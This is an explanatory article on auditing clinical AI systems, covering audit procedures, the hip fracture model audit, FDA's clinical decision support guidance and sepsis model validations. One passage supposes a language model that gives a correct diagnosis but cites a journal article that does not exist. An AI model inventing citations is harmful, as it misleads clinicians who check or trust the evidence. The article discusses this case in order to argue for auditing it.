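# Auditing AI systems that reason over biomedical data: what an audit of a clinical model should establish

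## Clinical models and what an audit of one is

A clinical model is an AI system whose output informs patient care or carries out part of it. It takes in a medical image, a patient's record, laboratory values, a biological sequence or clinical text, and returns a diagnosis, a risk score or advice. Researchers use similar systems to produce findings. An audit of such a system is a structured examination in which auditors test stated claims about the system against evidence and report the result to someone who can act on it, such as a hospital deciding whether to keep using the software. The claims can concern how often the system is right, what information its outputs depend on, whether the reasons it gives are true, or what it computes internally. Specialists disagree over whether an audit must show why a model gives its outputs or only that the outputs are good.

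### Four kinds of system

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label it has learned. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested one that scores the likelihood of a proximal femoral fracture, a break near the top of the thigh bone, from frontal X-rays of the hip. Its developers trained the 172-layer neural network on 45,786 images of single hips, 4,861 of which showed a fracture. Training adjusted the network until its scores matched the labels, without anyone writing rules for what a fracture looks like.

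Some clinical models compute a risk score from measurements in patient records. Robot Laura, a system in Brazilian hospitals, uses indicators such as oxygen saturation, respiratory rate, blood glucose and blood pressure to predict which patients will deteriorate, and alerts staff to them. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 centres, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). Each hospital's medical team negotiates the level at which an indicator triggers an alert, so the same software can behave differently in two hospitals, and an audit in one may not hold for the other.

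A language model answers a clinical question by writing free text, one word or part of a word at a time. An early example was Med-PaLM, which Google researchers introduced in 2022. They adapted a general language model to answer medical questions, from exam questions to those the public types into a search engine. Often an answer can't be checked against a single correct label, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge it.

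Models trained on biological sequences process DNA, RNA or protein as a string of letters. AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, scores how likely a change to one amino acid in a human protein is to cause disease. A laboratory might use such a score to choose which variants to study, or a geneticist might weigh it when interpreting a patient's test. These are different intended uses. A system's intended use is the stated task, patients, users and setting for which someone offers it, and most of what an auditor can say about the system depends on that use.

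### Measures of accuracy

Many of these systems produce a number, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the number counts as a positive result. Sensitivity is then the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves alone. A clinician with a positive result in hand usually wants a third figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on the other two and on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

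positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and 1,000 patients go through the model.

| | 2% have the disease | 30% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 300 |
| Correct positive results | 18 | 270 |
| False positive results | 98 | 70 |
| Positive predictive value | 18 of 116, or 15.5% | 270 of 340, or 79% |

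The model is the same in both columns. When the disease is rare, though, healthy patients are so numerous that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so the model catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUROC or AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, but not whether the threshold in use is sensible.

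### How an audit differs from neighbouring checks

Validating a model means measuring its performance on patients whose data was not used to train it. In external validation, those patients come from different places or periods than the training data. Validation usually produces a few averages. Auditors need those averages, but they also ask under which conditions the model errs and what happens to the patient when it does. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms*, written for a model that guides the use of blood cultures, criticizes the established guidelines for developing, testing and reporting clinical AI for not covering the clinical consequences of errors for individual patients.

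Regulatory review determines whether a company may market a device for a stated intended use. It generally happens before a particular hospital uses the device with its own patients and scanners, where the device can perform worse than expected. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) evaluated commercial software that looks for clots in the arteries of the lungs. The software missed 31.1% of the incidental clots that radiologists had detected on scans ordered for other reasons.

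A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an answer key, on which developers compare models. It represents a type of task rather than any one hospital's use of a system, and its key may contain mistakes. MedCalc-Bench, for example, contains questions that require calculating a clinical score from a patient's notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of this benchmark, rather than of a model, in which a language model checked the key against the notes and the scoring rules and flagged suspect answers, and a physician then spot-checked seven of the flags.

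Routine monitoring continues for as long as a hospital uses a system. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* recommends such monitoring to departments that have installed imaging AI. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a method from manufacturing in which staff track the model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts, set statistical limits around the normal range, and treat a value outside the limits as a breach. A breach shows that something has changed, but staff need something closer to an audit to learn what changed and for which patients it matters. In practice monitoring and auditing overlap, since hospitals can repeat an audit at intervals and use the last one as the baseline.

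### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the most fully developed audit procedure for clinical use. It adapts to medicine a framework that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published in 2020 for companies auditing their own AI of any kind. Auditors try to find the worst mistake a system could make, whereas ordinary evaluation looks for the best performance it can reach. They look mainly for failure modes, which are conditions under which a system errs repeatedly, rather than for single errors. Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if a plainly flawed process produced it. Developers and users can both carry out the audit, but a hospital can't change the model as a developer can. It can only change how it uses the model and on which patients.

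The auditors begin with scoping, in which they write down the system's intended use and its intended impact, meaning what should improve for patients or the health service if the system works. The hip fracture model's intended use covers both detecting fractures and the next step, admission under an orthopaedic team. Its intended impacts include faster surgery and less unnecessary imaging. The auditors also name any outcomes so severe that they should never occur, comparable to operating on the wrong limb.

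In the mapping step, the auditors work out which people and data they need, then draw two maps. The map of the AI system shows how data reach it, its input requirements, and the weaknesses reported in earlier studies. The map of the surrounding clinical task includes upstream conditions that make an error more likely, safeguards that might catch it, and the consequences if it is missed. The auditors then use both maps in a failure modes and effects analysis.

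This analysis is an engineering method for foreseeing how a process can go wrong. A team sets out the process step by step, lists how each step could fail, and records the causes and effects of each failure. Each failure then receives a risk priority number. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* gives the standard formula, in which the team scores severity, occurrence and detectability from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three. A high detectability score means that staff are unlikely to notice the failure in time. The hip fracture auditors used scales of 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death and an extreme loss of trust. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant once in six months at most. They left out detectability because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures in the existing workflow,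 and nearly all would have scored alike.

Liu and colleagues insist that the resulting number is "not a measure of safety" and that nobody should set a threshold on it to decide which risks are acceptable. The scores are subjective rankings on scales that each team defines for itself, and multiplying them can give very different risks the same result. On the hip fracture scales, a failure that could kill but happens twice a year would score 4 (4 × 1), and so would a harmless one that happens several times a day (1 × 4). Hospitals that do set a threshold choose very different ones. In the analyses collected in *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of paediatric care, the threshold for "high risk" ranges from above 65 to above 212.5, though not always on the same scales. Auditors can still use the number to rank a team's own list of risks, so that they know what to test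 first, and to compare one audit with the next.

Artifact collection is the gathering of documents and data. The training data are a low priority because a deep learning model can make almost no errors on them and still do badly on new patients. A datasheet describes which patients the data include and the methods of collection and labelling. It is easier to obtain than the data and may already point to a likely source of failure, such as a patient group with few cases. Records from live use often lack confirmed diagnoses, so auditors must fall back on adverse event registers and user complaints. Liu and colleagues would also like access to the model's code but think that submitting cases and reading the outputs gives most of the benefit.

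Liu and colleagues consider testing the most important step before action and the hardest to standardise. It has three parts. In exploratory error analysis, auditors go through the model's errors one at a time and look for common features. In subgroup testing, they compute performance separately for groups of patients. Some groups, such as those defined by age, sex or hospital, come straight from the records. In results that Liu and colleagues reprint for a system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, sensitivity stayed above 91% at all ten sites, but specificity ranged from 73.3% in two Singapore cohorts to 92.2% at one eye hospital. Other groups are specific to the task, such as a subtype of fracture or a make of scanner, and auditors may need to have cases labelled by hand before testing them. Small groups and many comparisons produce false alarms, so Liu and colleagues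 treat a bad subgroup result as a lead to confirm in a larger sample. In adversarial testing, auditors deliberately alter inputs or seek out difficult cases to see how the model behaves at its worst.

The auditors then consider the results in light of the intended use and decide what to do. Developers can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can add human checks, exclude certain patients from the system, or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues point out that excluded patients may end up with worse care. They also suggest that everyone involved agree beforehand on a minimum level of performance below which the hospital stops using the system at once. The objection to the risk priority number does not apply to this pass mark, because it is set on measured performance, but people can still disagree about how high it should be.

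The auditors record the tests, risks and decisions in a summary report and plan a re-audit, because models, scanners and patients change. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of guidance on bias and governance, found no formal requirement on how often to audit and no agreed list of the roles that an audit team must fill.

### The hip fracture audit

Before any clinical use, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied the method to their fracture model, compared the model with doctors, and validated it externally. The comparison used 200 fractured and 200 intact hips from emergency patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, none of whom were in the training data. Five radiologists read the same X-rays on diagnostic monitors, without clinical information.

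The model reached an AUROC of 0.994 and the radiologists 0.969. At the threshold its developers had chosen, the model had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. No radiologist in the study did better than a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 97.5%. But part of the gap comes from the scoring. The radiologists could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", and the main analysis counted that answer as no fracture, on the grounds that it would delay treatment. When the researchers counted it as a fracture instead, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985.

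For the external validation, the researchers ran the model, unchanged, on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUROC was 0.980, close to the Adelaide figure, but sensitivity at the original threshold fell to 75% because the model missed ten of the 40 fractures. Its scores had shifted downwards as a whole, which the AUROC did not reveal because the model still ranked fractured hips above intact ones. To get sensitivity back above 95%, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which gave a specificity of 87.8%. They concluded that the original threshold would have made the system clinically unusable at Stanford.

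In the audit, the model did about as well as the radiologists or better in the subgroups the team had defined in advance, by age, sex, and the type and location of the fracture. The one exception was subtle fractures, where it scored 0.964 against their 0.982, on nine cases. A radiologist then reviewed all ten of the model's errors and noticed that several of the bones looked abnormal. The team relabelled the 400 images and found six hips with Paget's disease, a disorder that distorts the structure of bone, or with a severely deformed femoral head. The model had got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50% against 2.5% overall. One error was a false alarm and the other two were missed fractures, which Liu and colleagues use to illustrate how a model can overlook an extremely obvious break.

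Another miss of this kind occurred in a bone without such disease. The broken parts had moved well out of place, and the researchers thought a human expert would be unlikely to make the same error. They guess, from heat maps of the image regions that influenced the score, that the model relies on a smooth curve along the inner edge of the bone, and that this patient's displaced pieces happened to form one. They add that little can be concluded from a single case.

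Six cases are also too few to settle much. By the standard exact method, three errors in six are compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings are statistically weak, but reply that the purpose was to discover possible dangers. That seems a reasonable but partial defence. The audit report sensibly recommends watching patients with Paget's disease closely, and excluding them from the intended use if more cases confirm the problem. A harder limitation is that the people who built the model also audited it. They had access to the images, the model and a specialist radiologist, but no data on race or ethnicity to test. A hospital that buys a product will rarely have as much access.

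### Audits since then

*The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) is a plan to test the procedure under those harder conditions by applying the same five steps to DERM, a commercial tool that sorts patients with suspected skin cancer and was already in use at University Hospitals Birmingham in England. It includes interviews with clinicians and developers about whether the procedure helps to detect and report safety problems.

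Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses many of the same questions by other methods. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes ModelAuditor, which uses a language model to plan much of the audit. The language model gathers details of the imaging devices, image compression, lighting and patients at the intended site, chooses measures of accuracy, and selects distortions of the test images that imitate those conditions. Software then measures how far performance drops. A complete audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop, which would make frequent re-audits practical. But simulated distortions can only expose failures that somebody thought to simulate, whereas a radiologist found the Paget's cases in Adelaide by looking at the model's wrong answers.

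The lung clot evaluation, *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, partly addresses the problem of small numbers. It analysed failures across the whole population in which the software was running and estimated which scan features were associated with missed clots, so the result did not depend on a few striking images.

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, conducted a broader audit of Robot Laura. It interviewed developers and clinical staff, examined how personal data was handled, and tested for differences between groups of patients. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* reports that the results differed by age and sex. It also presents the audit as proof that outsiders can examine a deployed system in a country like Brazil if someone funds the work.

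All of these check a single output. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) instead examines the series of decisions a clinical AI system makes during a case, each with only the evidence available at that point. The auditors rate every decision separately for potential harm and clinical validity, so a system can reach the right diagnosis and still fail because of an earlier decision. They then return to the first failure that someone could have acted on, give the system corrective feedback, and check whether its later decisions become defensible without creating a new danger.

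## What "the basis of an output" can mean

Suppose a hospital's software reads the record of an 82-year-old with pneumonia and recommends admission. A doctor who asks for the basis of this recommendation could get five answers. The software responded to the patient's age and oxygen level. It added up weighted scores, and the total passed a threshold. It wrote that the patient needs admission because of low oxygen. It cited a national guideline. Its developer had tested it on 20,000 earlier patients. Each answer uses "basis" in a different sense, and an auditor needs different evidence to check each one.

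### Five senses

Age and oxygen are the input information that the output depends on. To test a claim about an input, an auditor changes it, keeps the rest of the record fixed and runs the case again. If the recommendation stays the same across a wide range of oxygen levels in many patients, it probably doesn't depend on oxygen. A claim that the output doesn't depend on something, such as the patient's insurer, is false if changing only the insurer changes the output in even one case. This test is limited because medical records often contain the same information in more than one place. A model can infer age from a list of prescriptions, so if an auditor deletes the age field and the output stays the same, the model doesn't need that field, but its output may still depend on age.

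The weighted scores are part of the internal computation, the steps by which the model turned inputs into an output. In a simple scoring system, anyone can read these steps directly. A neural network performs millions of multiplications, so a useful claim about its steps has to be a summary, for instance that a certain internal feature represents low oxygen and raises the score. The claim is false if auditors change the feature and the score doesn't move as predicted. Auditors can sometimes also refute the claim using only the model's inputs and outputs, by finding a patient for whom the described steps would give a different answer from the model's, but they can't confirm it this way because different steps can lead to the same answers.

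The sentence about low oxygen is a reason that the system states. It claims that the patient's oxygen is low, which is false if the chart shows a normal level, and that this led the software to make its recommendation, which is false if something else did. A doctor can easily check the first claim against the chart, but the second is much harder to check, and the sentence's wording doesn't show whether it is true.

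An auditor can check the cited guideline without access to the model. The citation fails if the document doesn't exist, doesn't support the recommendation, covers different patients, or has a newer edition that changed the advice. But even a citation that passes these checks may have had no part in producing the output, since software can attach a suitable guideline after generating the recommendation.

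The 20,000 earlier patients are development and validation data, which support trusting the software in general. They give the same support to its bad recommendations as to its good ones. A claim about them is false if some test patients were also in the training data, or if someone repeats the analysis and gets different figures. Often the figures are correct but people draw the wrong conclusion from them. For example, the hip fracture model's sensitivity in Adelaide poorly predicted how many fractures it would find at Stanford.

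Inputs and computation cause an output, whereas guidelines and validation data are grounds for believing it. Readers tend to take a stated reason as both a cause of the output and a ground for believing it.

### The legal test in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, must apply a law that uses the word "basis" without defining it. According to the law's text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. First, it must not be intended to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns from equipment that acquires signals. Second, it must be intended to display or analyse medical information. Third, it must be intended to support health care professionals or give them recommendations. Fourth, it must be intended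 to let those professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

This last condition concerns the software's purpose, so a developer could meet it without anyone having measured whether doctors review anything. The same law has more practical criteria for bringing exempt software back under device rules. The health secretary can do this if the software's use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must consider whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis, as well as how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed.

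An image classifier like the hip fracture model is a device because it analyses images, however well its outputs are explained. Software that interprets a patient's DNA sequence is also a device, because FDA counts a sequence as a pattern. The question of basis therefore matters mainly for systems that work on records and text. Software that fails the test is still legal to sell, but it is regulated as a device, which often means review before it goes on the market.

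### What FDA asks developers to disclose

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that FDA issued on 29 January, sets out the agency's reading of the law. The guidance is not binding, and developers can choose another approach if it enables independent review. FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended use, the type of professional it is for and the patients. Most of its other recommendations correspond to one of the five senses of "basis".

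| Sense of "basis" | What FDA recommends that developers provide |
|---|---|
| Input information | The required inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be; with each output, a note of missing, corrupted or unexpected data |
| Internal computation | A plain-language summary of the general approach, and help in understanding how the logic applied to the patient |
| Stated reasons | Nothing specific |
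| Cited evidence | The guidelines or studies behind the recommendation, in a form the user can find and understand |
| Development and validation data | A description of the data, so that professionals can judge whether it represents their patients; results of clinical studies, including groups in which performance is untested or highly variable |

FDA's hypothetical examples show how much detail it expects. In one, a product suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its labelling states the purpose, users, patients and outputs, and mentions training on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. FDA would still regulate it as a device, because doctors can't tell what information it takes from the patient's record or the radiologist's report, how the cases divide by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which key variables influenced a recommendation.

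Another product ranks depression treatments by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. It discloses its inputs but doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient, so it too is a device. A product that ranks cancer drugs similarly isn't regulated as a device because it provides the full reports, identifies the best-matching studies, and summarizes the strength of each study.

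FDA thus covers inputs, cited evidence and validation data in some depth. Its treatment of computation works for software that matches a patient to a guideline, because describing that software's logic more or less describes the computation. For a neural network, a summary of the general approach explains little about how the network produced a particular output. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the 6 January version, criticizes FDA for presenting the guidance as focused on AI and then leaving AI out. The 29 January version does mention "AI/ML techniques" as one possible approach, but gives no advice on how to describe them.

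FDA's treatment of stated reasons is even weaker. It wants doctors to know which variables influenced a recommendation, but it doesn't ask developers to show that the variables they name actually influenced it. It suggests that some developers may need usability testing, which can show that doctors understand an explanation but not that the explanation is true.

FDA doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the basis condition, whatever its developer discloses, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. It is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them to. Urgency makes both errors more likely. A sepsis alarm that uses patient records is therefore a device. On this reading, whether doctors can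 review the basis depends on their situation as well as the information they get.

FDA doesn't define "time-critical", as Covington points out, and its examples don't make the limit clear. They include software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care, where the doctor might have days to respond. In 2022 FDA placed the time-critical rule under the condition about recommendations, and on 6 January 2026 it moved the rule to the condition about reviewing their basis. The National Law Review noticed that a reference to the old arrangement remained, possibly by oversight, and FDA deleted one such reference in the 29 January version.

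### The asthma rule

The basis of an output can be disclosed and still be unsafe to act on. In the 1990s researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a weight. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

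The pattern was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die without it, while 11% of all patients die. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthmatic patients is accurate for those who receive intensive care, but if hospitals use that prediction to send them home, it understates their risk by a factor of five.

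An auditor could check the rule in all five senses without finding a false claim. Asthma is a medical fact about the patient, unlike a shortcut such as the hospital where someone took an X-ray. The computation is a single readable rule. If the system gave asthma as its reason for a low score, that explanation would be faithful, and the system might also cite accurate statistics. Test patients from the same hospitals would also have received intensive care, so the rule would predict their outcomes well in validation. The false claim is the unstated assumption that the risk of dying under usual care equals the risk at home. To notice it, someone has to compare the basis with the intended use and know some medicine.

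The researchers did notice this and rejected the neural networks. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they didn't know what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a weight.

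It is unclear whether the networks had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues write that they "certainly" had, but Caruana (2017) writes "probably" in a set of slides, and neither source describes a test. An auditor could have tested this without looking inside a network, by changing asthma from yes to no in a set of records and comparing the scores. But the auditor would first have had to suspect asthma, whereas readable rules let the researchers find a problem they weren't looking for.

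For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It adds a baseline, a term for each input and terms for a few pairs of inputs:

risk score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + selected terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

Doctors can view every term as a graph. The model reached an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which is much harder to read. It learned the asthma pattern again, and doctors could delete that term or redraw its graph. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which the earlier study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect, but do not establish, that early or aggressive care explains these patterns too. They warn against reading the model causally, since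 its terms reflect correlations and would change if other inputs were added. So even when doctors can see the whole computation, they still have to work out which patterns are safe to act on.

### Same outputs, different computation

Two pneumonia models could give identical scores to all 4,352 test patients even though one responds to rapid breathing and the other to an order for a blood gas test, if doctors at these hospitals ordered the test for every patient who was breathing fast. An auditor couldn't distinguish the models by their validation results, but could do so by editing a record so that the patient breathes fast and has no test order. The models would then give different scores, as they would for real patients at a hospital that orders the test less often.

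If two models agree on every possible patient, as x(y + z) always equals xy + xz, the difference in their computations doesn't affect anyone's care. It matters to a developer who wants to modify one of them, but a hospital could use either. Agreement on every possible patient is hard to establish, however. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs, and even if each were a simple yes or no, there would be about 70 trillion combinations. A proof that the two computations are mathematically equivalent would establish that the models always agree, but 4,352 matching scores do not.

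### A correct diagnosis with an invented citation

Suppose a language model reads the notes of a 74-year-old with a new headache, pain on chewing and raised markers of inflammation. It correctly suggests giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness, but cites a journal article that doesn't exist to support this. The inputs are those a doctor would use and the stated reasons may be sound, but the claim about evidence is false.

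An audit that scores only diagnoses would count a correct diagnosis with an invented citation as a success. But a doctor who wants to review the recommendation independently, as the American law intends, will probably start with the citation. Looking it up wastes time, and a doctor who doesn't check may become more confident because of a study that doesn't exist. The same system could attach an equally convincing reference to a wrong diagnosis. The invented citation doesn't prove that the diagnosis came from a bad process, because the model may have recognised the symptoms and invented the article separately. An audit should therefore score citations and diagnoses separately.

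### When a correct output counts as an error

Liu and colleagues count a correct output as an error if it clearly came from a "flawed decision-making process", because it indicates a high risk of future errors. They want auditors to treat such an output about as cautiously as a wrong answer. For example, a model might detect a collapsed lung by spotting the drain that doctors have already inserted to treat it. The model would be right about treated patients but might miss the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most.

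This argument is about future errors, so it applies better to some of these cases than to others. It clearly applies to the model that relies on test orders. An invented citation is a sign that the model will invent more citations, but not necessarily that its diagnoses will be wrong. Whether a process is flawed also depends on its intended use. The asthma rule is a flawed guide to whom to send home, but it would work well for forecasting how many patients will die under current care.

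Adding such cases to the error count also makes error rates harder to compare. Auditors with more access to a model will find more flawed processes, so two teams could report different error rates for the same model on the same patients. Separate figures for wrong outputs and suspect processes would be clearer.

Liu and colleagues don't explain how to decide that a process is clearly flawed. A standard that required the process to match how the disease works would count much good prescribing as flawed, because doctors often don't know how a disease or its treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation, and they still don't fully understand how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder.

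A better standard follows from the argument about future errors. An auditor who calls a process flawed should be able to describe patients for whom it would give the wrong output, and explain why. Others can then test the model on such patients and reject the claim if the model does well. By this standard, a model that predicts sepsis from an unfamiliar combination of routine blood results is unexplained but not flawed.

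Sometimes the test would be unethical. Testing the asthma rule would have meant sending asthmatic patients home to see how many died, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. In this case, medical knowledge was enough to show that the rule was flawed. Where auditors have neither the knowledge nor an ethical test, they can't call a process flawed or sound, and should report it as unresolved.

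FDA makes a similar distinction without requiring a known mechanism. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a common blood test. If the developer adds genetic variants with no "established relevance" to the prediction, the software comes back under FDA's oversight. Peer-reviewed studies or clinical guidelines could establish that relevance even if nobody knew how the variants affect the heart.

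## What tests of performance establish

A hospital that can't find out how a model reaches its outputs can still measure how often they are right. But "the model performs well" may mean any of six things, which range from the weakest claim to the strongest, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

| Claim | What a test of it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate on held-out data | It learned something that carries over to patients outside its training data | Whether it works anywhere else |
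| It passes external validation | It works on patients from other places or periods | Whether a predicted risk of 20% means 20% |
| It is well calibrated | Its scores can serve as probabilities | Whether errors in different groups cancel out |
| It is accurate in subgroups | No tested group fares much worse than the average | Whether the same is true at a given hospital |
| It is accurate at the hospital that will use it | It works with local patients, equipment and habits | Whether anyone's care improves |
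| It benefits patients | Patients do better with it than without it | Whether the benefit lasts as patients, staff and software change |

Held-out data, which the developers set aside before training, usually come from the same hospitals and years as the training data, so a model that relies on a pattern specific to those hospitals will still look accurate on them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treated early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported its accuracy as 77% to 83%, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood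 Institute.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUROC of only 0.63. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was within Epic's recommended range according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It missed the other 67%, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 alerts.

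The researchers and Epic measured slightly different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that the company defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The two sides also differed over when sepsis begins.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation of the same model on 77,000 adults. Over the whole hospital stay, a patient with sepsis got a higher score than a patient without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on tests and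 treatments that doctors ordered because they already thought the patient might have sepsis. The 87% is correct, but it doesn't measure how well the model gives the early warning that hospitals wanted.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, using only scores from before the onset of sepsis. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases there.

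| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers used only scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (which helps to detect sepsis). The 2021 and 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to the current version. They still matter to many hospitals because more than 100 organisations were using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 using version 2.

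The new figures also have gaps. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so a model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total. All four health systems had retrained the model, so the study tested four local variants. Its results don't show how the model would do at a hospital that skipped the retraining.

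The alerts could also have influenced the outcome they were tested against. Doctors at the four sites received them, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could be counted as a confirmed case. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this didn't happen often.

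Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, and storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 by the same definition of sepsis, within the range of the other sites. But it fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order, a much larger drop than at the other sites. It is still uncertain how much earlier than doctors version 2 recognizes sepsis.

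### Calibration and subgroups

If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the disease. The AUROC measures only ranking, not calibration. Version 2's scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The thresholds differ so much between sites that a hospital using another's could get far more alerts than planned, or miss many more patients.

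Dutta and colleagues also rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated a calibration error of 0.05, which means that predicted and observed risks differed by five percentage points on average. Only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have a lower error, about 0.03, without detecting any cases. A hospital can learn more from the paper's plot of predicted against observed risk than from the single number.

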